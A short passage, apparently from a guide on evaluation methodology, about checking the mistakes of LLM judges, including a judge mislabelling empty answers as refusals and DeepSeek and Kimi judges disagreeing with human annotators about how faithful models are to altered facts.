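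It also helps to read the judge's mistakes. Dasu and colleagues found that their judge often labelled an empty answer a refusal, apparently because its note described the request as impossible. They added a fixed rule for responses where the model ran out of space before answering. For the specimen prompt, the creator should review true additions, hedged claims and inferences separately, with particular attention to true additions, because a judge may accept them despite the prompt.

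Researchers should also compare the judge's errors across the groups they are studying. Kochelka and colleagues altered some facts in their data to test whether models are less faithful to data that contradicts their prior knowledge. Altering the facts lowered faithfulness by 0.18 points according to DeepSeek's scores, but by only 0.05 according to Kimi's. Kimi also scored faithfulness higher than the human annotators did, by 0.35 points on true data and 0.16 on altered data. The 0.19-point difference between those errors is almost four times the effect Kimi measured, so even the more reliable judge's scores can't establish whether the models were less faithful to the altered data.
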